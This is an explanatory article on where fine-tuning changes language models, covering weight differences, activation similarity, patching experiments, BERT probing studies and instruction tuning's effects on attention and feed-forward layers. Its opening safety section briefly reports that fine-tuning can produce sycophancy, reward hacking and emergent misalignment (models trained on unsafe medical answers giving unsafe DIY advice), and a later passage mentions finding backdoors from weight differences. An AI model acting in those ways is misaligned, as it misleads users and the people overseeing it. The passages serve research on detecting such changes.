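# Where fine-tuning changes a language model, and whether it can be predicted

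## Fine-tuning and four meanings of "where"

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, to adapt a model to medicine or law, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones shows how each weight changed, but not necessarily where in the model the new behaviour sits. Different methods for locating it often identify different layers, even in the same model, partly because "where" covers at least four separate questions.

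Much of the interest in the subject comes from safety. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the intended task). Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also lead to broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on unsafe answers to medical questions and found that the models then gave unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs as well.

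A developer who knew which parts of a model carried such a change could examine those parts after each new fine-tune, or try to reverse the change without retraining. But the developer would need to know which meaning of "where" the finding used, because the layers whose weights changed most may be a poor place to try to reverse the change.

### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The five models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared have between 28 and 64 layers.

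Attention, one of the two parts of a standard transformer layer, carries information between tokens. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of "bank", whose meaning depends on whether it appears near "river" or "payment". Attention lets the vector for "bank" take in information from the vector for "river". Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes its own relevance scores for the other tokens. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much attention one token gives another, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head passes on.

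The other part is the feed-forward network, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. In its standard form, it multiplies the vector h by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix: W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each number in σ(W₁h + b₁) is the output of one feed-forward neuron. There are usually several times as many neurons as numbers in h.

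Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that a layer computes, leaving aside a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′).

The residual stream is the running vector for each token. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward networks have added so far. This sum lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from individual components, as Barez and colleagues explain. It also makes two models harder to compare, because whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream and becomes part of the input to later layers. Changing a single weight in an early layer can therefore change the values in every later layer.

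Activations are the values that a part of the model produces for a given input. They differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed once training stops. Fine-tuning changes activations only by changing the weights.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning, in the broad sense, is any training after that. In a before-and-after comparison, the "base model" is the model before the fine-tuning under study. It may already be a finished assistant, as all five starting models were in Mukherjee and colleagues' study.

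Task fine-tuning trains a model for one job. For instance, in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, updating every weight. Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to answer a request instead of continuing the text.

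Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict people's rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model, and limits how far the language model can drift from a fixed reference model.

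Reinforcement learning can work without human judgement when a simple rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose training rewarded correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same question. *WildTrace* (2026) describes it as crediting each answer according to its reward relative to the others in the group.

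Developers often combine these methods in stages. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this trend from early instruction tuning to today's longer pipelines. The differences between a released assistant and its original pre-trained model may therefore come from several kinds of training, and a researcher who compares only those two models cannot tell which stage caused which change.

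Any of these methods can update all the weights or only some. The usual notation for the result is ΔW, the weight difference: the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights. In full fine-tuning ΔW has as many entries as the model has weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much cheaper alternative, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

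W = W₀ + ΔW = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before, and training then changes only A and B. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers. LoRA with r = 4 adjusts about 98,000. Over the whole of GPT-3 the trainable share can fall to 0.01% of the original weights.

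LoRA is attractive for locating a fine-tune because it stores the weight change separately from the original weights. But the experimenter partly decides where that change goes. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention matrices and froze the feed-forward networks, both for simplicity and to save parameters, so finding the whole weight change in attention would only reflect that choice.

### Four questions and a two-step model

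Asking where a fine-tune acted can mean asking where the weights changed or where the activations changed. It can also be a causal question about where undoing the change, or copying it into the base model, alters the behaviour. An engineer may instead want to know which part of the model could have been trained alone with the same result.

These questions come apart even in a model small enough to work through by hand. Take two steps, with one weight in each:

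y = w₂ × w₁ × x.

Let x = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 10. Step 1 produces 1 and step 2 multiplies it by 10, so y = 10. Suppose fine-tuning raises w₁ to 1.1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. Step 1 then produces 1.1 and y becomes 11.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weight | 0.1 | 0 |
| Change in the activation after the step | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Base model's output with the fine-tuned activation put in here | 11 | 11 |
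| Base model's output with the fine-tuned weight put in here | 11 | 10 |
| Weight that would give y = 11 if only this step were trainable | w₁ = 1.1 | w₂ = 11 |

Fine-tuning changed only the weight in step 1. The activation changes more after step 2 because that step multiplies the difference it receives by ten. Replacing either activation in the base model with its fine-tuned value reproduces the fine-tuned output, so this test doesn't distinguish the two steps. Copying the fine-tuned weights into the base model one at a time does, because only w₁ changes the output. But training could have produced the same output for every x by leaving w₁ alone and raising w₂ to 11.

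Which activation changed more also depends on whether one measures the change in absolute terms or relative to the activation's original size. The activation after step 2 moved ten times as far as the one after step 1, but each grew by exactly 10%.

In a full-sized model, each question needs its own kind of measurement. To find where the weights changed, one computes ΔW for each matrix and usually reduces it to a single number, often the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). This requires no prompts, but by itself it doesn't show which behaviour a change affects. If fine-tuning trains a model in both a new tone and a new skill, each matrix has only one ΔW, which combines the effects of both. Activation changes depend on the prompts, so a comparison on mathematics questions may look quite different from one on casual conversation. They also include changes passed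 on from earlier layers, as in the toy model.

Answering the causal question requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from another run or another model and observes how the output changes. Weight patching replaces the component's weights instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, argue that the two tests find different things, because a component can look crucial when it only gathers or amplifies a signal from earlier in the model. When the instruction was to answer in capital letters, activation patching pointed more to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed more to neurons in early ones. Li and colleagues found that the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones that matter most for the task.

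Copying a change and undoing it can also give different answers. Copying a fine-tuned component into the base model tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, while undoing the change in the fine-tuned model tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Barez and colleagues point out that transformers can represent the same information redundantly in many components. If two layers can each produce a behaviour alone, copying either one will suggest that the behaviour is located there. But if only one is undone, the behaviour remains, which will suggest that it is located elsewhere.

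Confined training differs because it creates a new fine-tune instead of examining the old one. The researcher freezes most of the model, trains the rest and compares the results. The alternatives are exactly equivalent in the toy model, but in a language model, whether two results are the same depends on what one checks. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training only the last three layers could teach a model to give unsafe medical answers about as thoroughly as training all of them, but with less spread to other subjects, a difference that testing only the medical questions would have missed.

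*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) took all four kinds of measurement on Mistral-7B and on versions of OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It used these families because their developers had released versions with supervised fine-tuning alone, before any preference tuning. Weights and activations both changed most near the top of the model. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the weight change per layer was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last one. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a similarity score between the base and fine-tuned activations stayed above 0.98 until layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end.

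The interventions give no such support. Exchanging the last fifth of the layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.002, and exchanging the middle layers raised it by 0.003. New LoRA adapters trained on only the middle three fifths of the layers reached an accuracy of 0.30 on grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 0.27 for adapters in every layer and 0.22 for adapters in the bottom fifth alone.

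Zhao, Gong and their co-workers conclude that the middle layers combine new information with what the model already has. They may be right, but their evidence is uneven. Differences of two or three thousandths, which they themselves call marginal, are too small to support a causal claim. The measurements also come from different fine-tunes. The activation comparisons and layer exchanges use the released models, the weight changes come from a further training run, and the adapters come from additional runs. Training the middle layers on mathematics worked, which shows that they are a good place for that training, but not that the original instruction tuning had its effect there.

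### Explaining a fine-tune and predicting one

Researchers can ask all four questions to explain a fine-tune that has already happened. They have the models from before and after fine-tuning, usually know what the new behaviour is, and want to find what inside the model accounts for it. This work is often called model diffing, which the Alignment Forum's *Model Diffing* page defines as "the study of mechanistic changes introduced during fine-tuning". Prediction is harder, and the word has two distinct meanings.

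One task is to infer how fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour from the weight difference, without being told what the fine-tuning did. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines this task precisely. A method is given a model M, a fine-tuned version M′ and a question in ordinary language about how they differ, and it must produce a correct answer. An investigator could use such a method to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, without having the training data or guessing the trigger.

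LoRA adapters are a natural test case, but adapters with different weights can produce the same model. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the pairs (B, A) and (BR, R⁻¹A) have the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts every adapter into a standard form before trying to infer from it what the adapter does and how well it performs.

The other kind of prediction is made earlier and uses the base model, the dataset and the training settings to estimate what the fine-tune will do. *TuneAhead* (2026) estimates the score that a model would reach after full training, using a predictor trained on past fine-tuning runs. A developer could use the estimate to decide whether a run is worth paying for. But a predicted score doesn't necessarily identify the layers that will change.

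The two-step model shows why predicting the outcome of training is different from predicting where the weights will change. Suppose the training data consist of one example, x = 1 with a target of 11. It is easy to predict that successful training will give y = 11x, but how much each weight changes depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, would in small steps take w₁ from 1 to about 1.099 and w₂ from 10 to only about 10.01, because the output is ten times as sensitive to w₁. Adam, a common training algorithm that evens out the step sizes, would raise both by roughly 0.09. The two methods change the weights differently, even though the base model, data and final behaviour are the same.

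## How fine-tuning changes BERT's representations

The first detailed studies of where fine-tuning changes a model used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Google trained it on books and English Wikipedia to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage followed another, rather than to write text. Each token can take information from the words on both sides. Every input begins with a special classification token, and developers often use its final vector as a summary of the whole text. To adapt BERT to a task, they add a small output layer and train the model for a few passes through a labelled dataset. Most of these studies used a version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, which was small enough for researchers to fine-tune many times and compare the results. Researchers usually call a token's vector after a given layer its representation, which is one kind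 of activation.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven language-understanding tasks and compared its attention patterns before and after. The last two layers changed most on every task except recognising duplicate questions. Scores rose by 35.9 points on average, which the researchers attributed to task-specific features in those two layers. But their comparison shows only where attention changed, not whether the change improved the scores. In *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) also found that the lower layers changed less, and suggested that layers near the input learn more transferable representations.

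Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, went further by applying several methods to the same three fine-tunes:

- MNLI is a set of 433,000 sentence pairs. The model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuned BERT was right 83.3% of the time.
- SQuAD contains over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The model marks where the answer starts and ends. BERT scored 89.2 out of 100 on a measure that gives credit for partial overlap.
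- Dependency parsing means finding the grammatical links between words. In "the dog chased a cat", both "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased". BERT found the correct link and its type for 96.3% of words.

### What probes could recover after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues first checked whether fine-tuning had erased what BERT already encoded about language. They used edge probes, which are shallow neural networks trained to predict a linguistic label from the model's vectors for a word or a pair of phrases. The label might be a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same person. The model stays frozen while the probe trains, and the probe's score on new sentences shows how well the vectors support that prediction.

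A high score could come from the probe's own learning, so they added two baselines. One used only BERT's embedding layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its context, and the other used a BERT with random weights. The table shows the original model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the change in points for each alternative.

| Property | Original BERT | Embeddings only | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
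|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Phrase type | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical dependency | 95.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Type of named entity | 96.2 | −6.6 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
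| Participant properties | 84.6 | −6.6 | −12.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two nouns | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

In the random-weight column, a probe on an untrained BERT scored about 84 on parts of speech, so a high score without such a baseline is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar.

Merchant and colleagues describe the effects of fine-tuning as comparable to the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points, but this is true of only 13 of the 24 entries. Training on SQuAD lowered the score on semantic roles by 2.9 points, and training on parsing raised the score on phrase types by more than four. Neither change looks like noise. Their broader conclusion, that most of the linguistic information remained available, is safer, because the loss from fine-tuning in every row was at most a little over a fifth of either baseline's loss.

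They also used structural probes, which test whether distances between vectors match distances in a sentence's grammatical tree. The researcher learns one matrix B, with 512 rows and 768 columns, so that for any two words i and j

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between i and j in the tree,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' vectors at the chosen layer. A companion probe estimates a word's depth in the tree from ‖Bh‖². Parsing training improved the results from as early as layer 5. MNLI and SQuAD training made them slightly worse, mainly in the final layer.

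### Measuring the change in each layer

Probes detect only the properties that researchers train them to find. To measure change more broadly, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA tests whether tokens with similar vectors before fine-tuning still have similar vectors afterwards, rather than comparing each token's old and new vectors directly.

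They ran the same 5,000 tokens through the base model and the fine-tuned model. At each layer of each model, they computed the cosine similarity of every distinct pair of token vectors, about 12.5 million pairs per layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The RSA score for a layer is the Pearson correlation between the base model's similarities and the fine-tuned model's.

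To illustrate the calculation with three tokens, suppose that in the base model "river" has the vector (1, 0), "bank" has (0.8, 0.6) and "money" has (0, 1). Fine-tuning moves "bank" to (0.6, 0.8) and does not change the other two.

| Pair | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| river, bank | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| river, money | 0 | 0 |
| bank, money | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each column averages 0.467. Subtracting the average leaves (0.333, −0.467, 0.133) for the base model and (0.133, −0.467, 0.333) for the fine-tuned one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.307. The squares in each list add up to 0.347, so the score is 0.307 / 0.347 = 0.88. This is fairly high even though the nearest neighbour of "bank" has changed from "river" to "money".

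Rotating all three vectors by 90 degrees would leave every cosine the same and give an RSA score of 1. This invariance is useful for comparing two models that encode the same relationships along different axes. But the next layer's weights are tuned to particular axes, so a rotation could disrupt the model without changing the score.

On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning on each of the three tasks changed the upper layers most and the layers nearest the input very little. MNLI had the smallest effect, with the second-to-last layer still scoring 0.84. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Parsing changed lower layers than the other two tasks did, starting at layers 4 and 5, about where the structural probe began to improve.

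Fine-tuning also changed BERT's activations more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. This was true of the MNLI model on MNLI sentence pairs and the SQuAD model on SQuAD passages. The models hadn't seen the evaluation examples in training, so memorisation doesn't explain the difference. The score of 0.84 was measured on Wikipedia, which is much like BERT's original training data, so it doesn't reflect the larger change on task text.

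### Freezing and removing layers

RSA doesn't show whether a change matters for the task, so Merchant and her co-workers ran two more experiments, both of which required fine-tuning again. In partial freezing, they fixed the embeddings and the bottom k layers at their original values, trained the rest and measured the task score as k increased. In truncation, they removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the shortened model to estimate how much processing each task needs.

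MNLI accuracy didn't fall much until the freezing reached the last two layers. SQuAD scores dropped clearly once three or fewer layers could change. Parsing scores fell sooner as more layers were frozen. The order of the three tasks is the same as in RSA, which is the best reason to think the similarity scores reflected something relevant to the tasks.

A BERT cut down to its first three layers did about as well on MNLI as the full model, and five layers were enough for SQuAD. (The paper's chart caption gives a more cautious figure, with both tasks near full performance by layer 6.) So developers can teach BERT MNLI by training only a few layers at the top, or by keeping only the first few layers and training those. Both experiments show which layers are enough for learning MNLI, but not which layers are responsible for the new behaviour when all 12 are trained together.

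The deeper change from parsing is also surprising because earlier probing had found a good deal of syntax in BERT before any fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a tree takes several layers of processing. However, they trained the parser for 20 passes through the data, while the standard recipe uses only a few. Longer training may account for some of the deeper change in activations, but it doesn't explain why freezing layers hurt parsing sooner.

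### Label clusters and pooled vectors

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes, from 2 to 12 layers, on tasks such as tagging parts of speech and classifying the meanings of prepositions, then examined the resulting vectors. Their method, DirectProbe, groups the vectors into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and no two clusters overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, some examples with the same label are in different clusters.

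Fine-tuning gathered vectors with the same label into fewer clusters. In the smallest model, the number of part-of-speech clusters fell from 3,936 to 20, although accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. In the 12-layer model, the labels of four of the five tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, so the output layer could have learned those tasks with no change to the vectors, but fine-tuning still moved the clusters farther apart.

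The distances between clusters also help to explain how fine-tuning on one task affects accuracy on another. Zhou and Srikumar tested the 12-layer model on labelling the functions of prepositions, a task with 40 labels. Accuracy was 87.8% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same task moved every label further from its nearest neighbour and raised accuracy to 89.6%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one category, moved every label closer to its nearest neighbour and lowered accuracy from 87.8% to 83.2%.

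To compare a layer before and after fine-tuning, they measured the distances between all pairs of labels in both versions and correlated the two sets. Lower layers changed little. In the upper layers the correlation stayed above 0.5, which they informally describe as changing only "slightly". That seems to understate the change, since a correlation of 0.5 means that the original distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

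Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One of their probes detects whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have swapped places. After they fine-tuned BERT to judge grammatical acceptability, this probe's accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 points in layers 7 to 12 but only 0.1 in the lower layers. The increase suggests that BERT had learned more about word order.

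That gain appeared when the probe used only the classification token's vector. With the average of all the tokens' vectors, the gain fell to 1.5 points, and the original BERT's averaged vectors already did about as well as the fine-tuned classification token. Most of the information was already in the model, and fine-tuning seems mainly to have gathered it into the token that the output layer uses. Attention patterns in RoBERTa support this explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the classification token spread its attention over more words in the last three layers. When Mosbach and co-workers trained the output layer on averaged vectors instead, the token's attention changed much less.

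Sentiment training, by contrast, reduced the word-order probe's accuracy in the upper layers by 4.6 points in BERT and 7.2 in RoBERTa, and averaging the tokens did not remove the loss. These losses are larger than any that Merchant and her co-workers found, but the probes differ. Mosbach's are linear, while Merchant's edge probes are small neural networks that can recover information stored less directly. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have made the information harder to extract without removing it.

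They also attached BERT's original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned model and found that the model had become worse at filling in hidden words. They then restored the original layers one at a time, from the top down, and found that changes in the last layers had caused most of the damage. This intervention gives causal evidence about how changes in the upper layers harmed an old ability, but it doesn't show which layers the new ability depends on.

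### Why the upper layers change most

Merchant and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the task. Training calculates how to adjust each weight by passing an error signal, the gradient, backwards from the output. If the gradient shrinks on the way, the layers nearest the output receive the largest updates. This could concentrate changes in the late layers for almost any dataset.

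Shrinking gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the depth of change varied with the task. The training algorithm also matters, since Merchant and colleagues trained their parser with Adam, whose more even steps can offset a weaker gradient in the early layers.

Small changes could also accumulate from layer to layer, as in the two-step model. ALBERT is a useful test of this because all its layers share the same weights, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights by the same amount. Yet in Mosbach's experiments, sentiment training reduced the word-order probe's accuracy by 1.9 points in ALBERT's lower layers and by 5.2 in its upper ones. Larger weight changes near the output can't explain that difference. In BERT, whose layers have separate weights, both accumulation and larger weight changes may contribute, and activation measurements alone can't separate them.

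Some late-layer change may also come from adapting the model to a new answer format. Merchant and co-workers noticed that the output layer's similarity score depended strongly on whether the task used the classification token or marked individual words. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found similar evidence in robot-control models. It compared two models built on Llama 2 and fine-tuned on the same tasks, one expressing the robot's movements as discrete tokens and the other as continuous numbers. Their activations differed mainly in the final third of the layers. Among models with the same output format but different training tasks, similarity in the last layer stayed between 0.973 and 0.992.

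Zhou and Srikumar leave the cause open and recommend studying the parameters themselves during training.

### What probes and similarity scores can miss

A probe can detect information that a model does not use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with older kinds of network. They trained classifiers only on MNLI pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of other sentences from one network's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of unrestricted pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison on the full dataset, replacing those vectors with random ones before training cut the probe's accuracy on tense from 82% to 61%.

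Fine-tuned BERT may also retain information that it doesn't use. Merchant et al. cite earlier studies in which fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts, such as the number of words two sentences shared, and often did not use syntax. Using their own probes, they found that the syntactic information was still present. A probe score can therefore stay the same even when fine-tuning greatly changes how the model reaches its answers.

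RSA has the opposite weakness, because it includes every difference between vectors, whether or not the model uses it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five dimensions dominate the similarities between vectors in models like BERT. Removing just one of them often changed which tokens counted as similar, yet these dimensions did not drive the models' behaviour. The three-token example shows the effect if "river" and "money" also have a third coordinate of 3, "bank" has a third coordinate of 0, and fine-tuning changes none of these. The base similarities, in the order of the table, become 0.25, 0.90 and 0.19, and the fine-tuned ones become 0.19, 0.90 and 0.25. The score rises from 0.88 to 0.99, although "bank" has moved just as it did before.

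Because RSA can pick up irrelevant signals, Merchant et al. trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the influence of chance differences between runs, but it wouldn't help if every copy had a few dominant dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* recommends standardising the dimensions before comparing vectors.

A similarity score can also fall when nothing important has changed. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that when inputs have certain symmetries, representations that work equally well can produce different similarity matrices. Ordinary training can make a network drift from one such representation to another. They demonstrate this in networks that encode images, so it is uncertain how much it affects language models. The survey *Similarity of Neural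 Network Models* (2023) also notes that different measures can give materially different results for the same two models.

### Later models

Several later model families show the same late-layer pattern as BERT. Li and colleagues found it in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. They used centred kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares pairwise similarities, and which equals 1 when these are unchanged. The largest changes came in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where the score fell to between about 0.7 and 0.9. Zhao and colleagues also measured a late drop in instruction-tuned OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B.

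The extent of the change still varies by task. *SliceFine* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on six of the language-understanding tasks common in BERT research. Fine-tuning on sentiment and grammatical acceptability changed the upper layers more as the rank of the update increased. On two tasks that involve recognising sentences with the same meaning, even the final layer stayed close to the original. One of these, the duplicate-question task, was also the exception Kovaleva and her co-workers found in 2019.

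## How instruction tuning changes attention and feed-forward layers

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied what instruction tuning changes inside a model, whereas similarity scores show only how much each layer changed. They described the parts of several models in words and compared the descriptions before and after tuning. Their main pair was LLaMA-7B, a general text predictor from Meta, and Vicuna-7B, the same model fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna's training was supervised, with no preference tuning, so this pair allows a cleaner comparison than most public pairs. They repeated part of the analysis on Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All four models have 32 layers.

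### Which prompt words influence the response

Wu and colleagues first measured how much each word of a prompt affects each word of the response. In principle, one removes prompt word xₙ and sees how far the probability of response word yₘ falls:

I(n, m) = p(yₘ | context) − p(yₘ | context without xₙ),

where the context is the prompt plus the response so far. Repeating this for every pair of words would be slow, so they estimated it from the gradient. They multiplied the sensitivity of the output to the word's starting vector by that vector.

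The raw scores aren't comparable across response words, because models are more confident about common words than about rare ones. Wu and colleagues therefore divided each score by the largest one for the same response word, put the results on a scale up to 10, and set scores of 7 or less to zero. They then combined each prompt word's scores into an "importance density":

density = (sum of the scores) / (sum of their fourth powers)^(1/4).

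A prompt word that affects only one response word has a density of 1. One that affects 16 response words equally has a density of 16/2 = 8. High density therefore means that a word's influence extends across much of the response. (Wu and colleagues describe concentrated influence as raising the density, but their formula does the opposite.)

The researchers marked the instruction in each prompt by hand and judged whether the response followed it, even if its facts were wrong. The table gives the average density of the instruction words on three sets of prompts, further adjusted to make the prompts comparable.

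| Prompts | Vicuna, instruction followed | Vicuna, not followed | Vicuna, all responses | LLaMA, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 1.23 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| LIMA | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| MT-Bench | 1.46 | 0.93 | 1.34 | 1.18 |

Every difference is statistically significant, but the two models' scores overlap a good deal. Their averages differ by 0.17 to 0.29, while the standard deviations are around 0.5. Each model also wrote its own responses, so LLaMA's lower density may partly reflect what it wrote. Scoring both models on the same response would have ruled this out.

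High density doesn't guarantee that a model followed the instruction, either. In one example, Vicuna just repeated the question in several forms, yet the instruction words still scored highly. In another, it rewrote a wordy sentence competently, but the influential words were "The sentence you" rather than "Rewrite". This first finding is about the whole model and doesn't identify any particular layer.

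### Attention heads as word pairs

The second method describes an attention head from its weights alone, without any prompt. Each dimension of the query and key matrices contributes separately to how strongly one word attends to another. For each dimension, Wu and colleagues listed the 100 words that most activate the query side and the 100 that most activate the key side. They paired words across the two lists only if the words' vectors in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, were unusually similar. They then described the head by its most frequent pairs. One head in Vicuna's last layer had pairs such as "soldier" and "war", "restaurant" and "tea", and "exponent" and "multiplication".

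These lists differed more between LLaMA and Vicuna in deeper layers. Even in the last layer, seven heads for which Wu and colleagues give figures kept 62% to 72% of their pairs.

To test whether the changes were related to instructions, the researchers compared 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", with 3,000 frequent verbs. For each verb, they took the heads in which the number of pairs containing it had changed, and calculated the share in which the number had risen. A share near 50% means that increases and decreases were about equally common.

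| Layers | Vicuna, instruction verbs | Vicuna, frequent verbs | Mistral-Instruct, instruction verbs | Mistral-Instruct, frequent verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 66% | 50% | 69% | 53% |
| 9–16 | 62% | 51% | 56% | 52% |
| 17–24 | 52% | 51% | 67% | 53% |
| 25–32 | 43% | 49% | 57% | 52% |

The difference between the two kinds of verb is statistically significant only in layers 1 to 8 (p = 0.005 for Vicuna and 0.011 for Mistral-Instruct). Wu and colleagues also mention the middle layers, but the evidence there is weak (p = 0.13 for Vicuna). With eight comparisons, one might be significant by chance, so the more persuasive evidence is that the same layers stand out in two separately trained families.

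The heads changed most in the late layers, but it was mainly the early heads that became associated with more instruction verbs. The method may explain part of this difference. It describes every head using the words' starting vectors, which are the real input only to the first layer and may be a poor guide to what activates a late head. The lack of a clear result in the late layers is therefore only weak evidence that heads there didn't become more responsive to instructions.

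Wu and colleagues described the early heads in readable terms but did not test their causal role by disabling them or by copying their weights into LLaMA, as weight patching would. It therefore remains unknown whether Vicuna needs these heads to follow instructions.

### Feed-forward layers as concepts

Each feed-forward neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Because a single neuron's vector often mixes unrelated meanings, Wu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which a layer's neuron vectors vary most. For each of the first 300 directions in a layer, they listed the 15 words that lie furthest along it and asked ChatGPT to name the concept the words share. They then asked ChatGPT which kinds of task the concept could help with, allowing more than one.

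| Share of concepts useful for | LLaMA | Vicuna | Mistral | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 51.5% | 53.5%* | 54.1% | 53.5% |
| Coding | 28.6% | 29.5%* | 29.7% | 31.9%* |
| Mathematics | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 5.3%* |
| Translation | 26.3% | 25.3%* | 24.1% | 23.3% |

*Statistically significant difference from the base model.

ChatGPT also sorted the concepts by linguistic type, such as word structure, syntax and meaning, and the proportion of each type didn't change significantly. Wu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning "rotates" existing knowledge toward users' tasks. The amount of variation along successive directions is almost identical in LLaMA and Vicuna, which is consistent with a rotation but also with any sufficiently small change.

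The shifts are small, and only the increase in coding is significant in both families. The significance tests appear to rest on five repetitions of ChatGPT's labelling. If so, they show that the differences exceed the noise in the labels, but not that another training run would produce the same shift.

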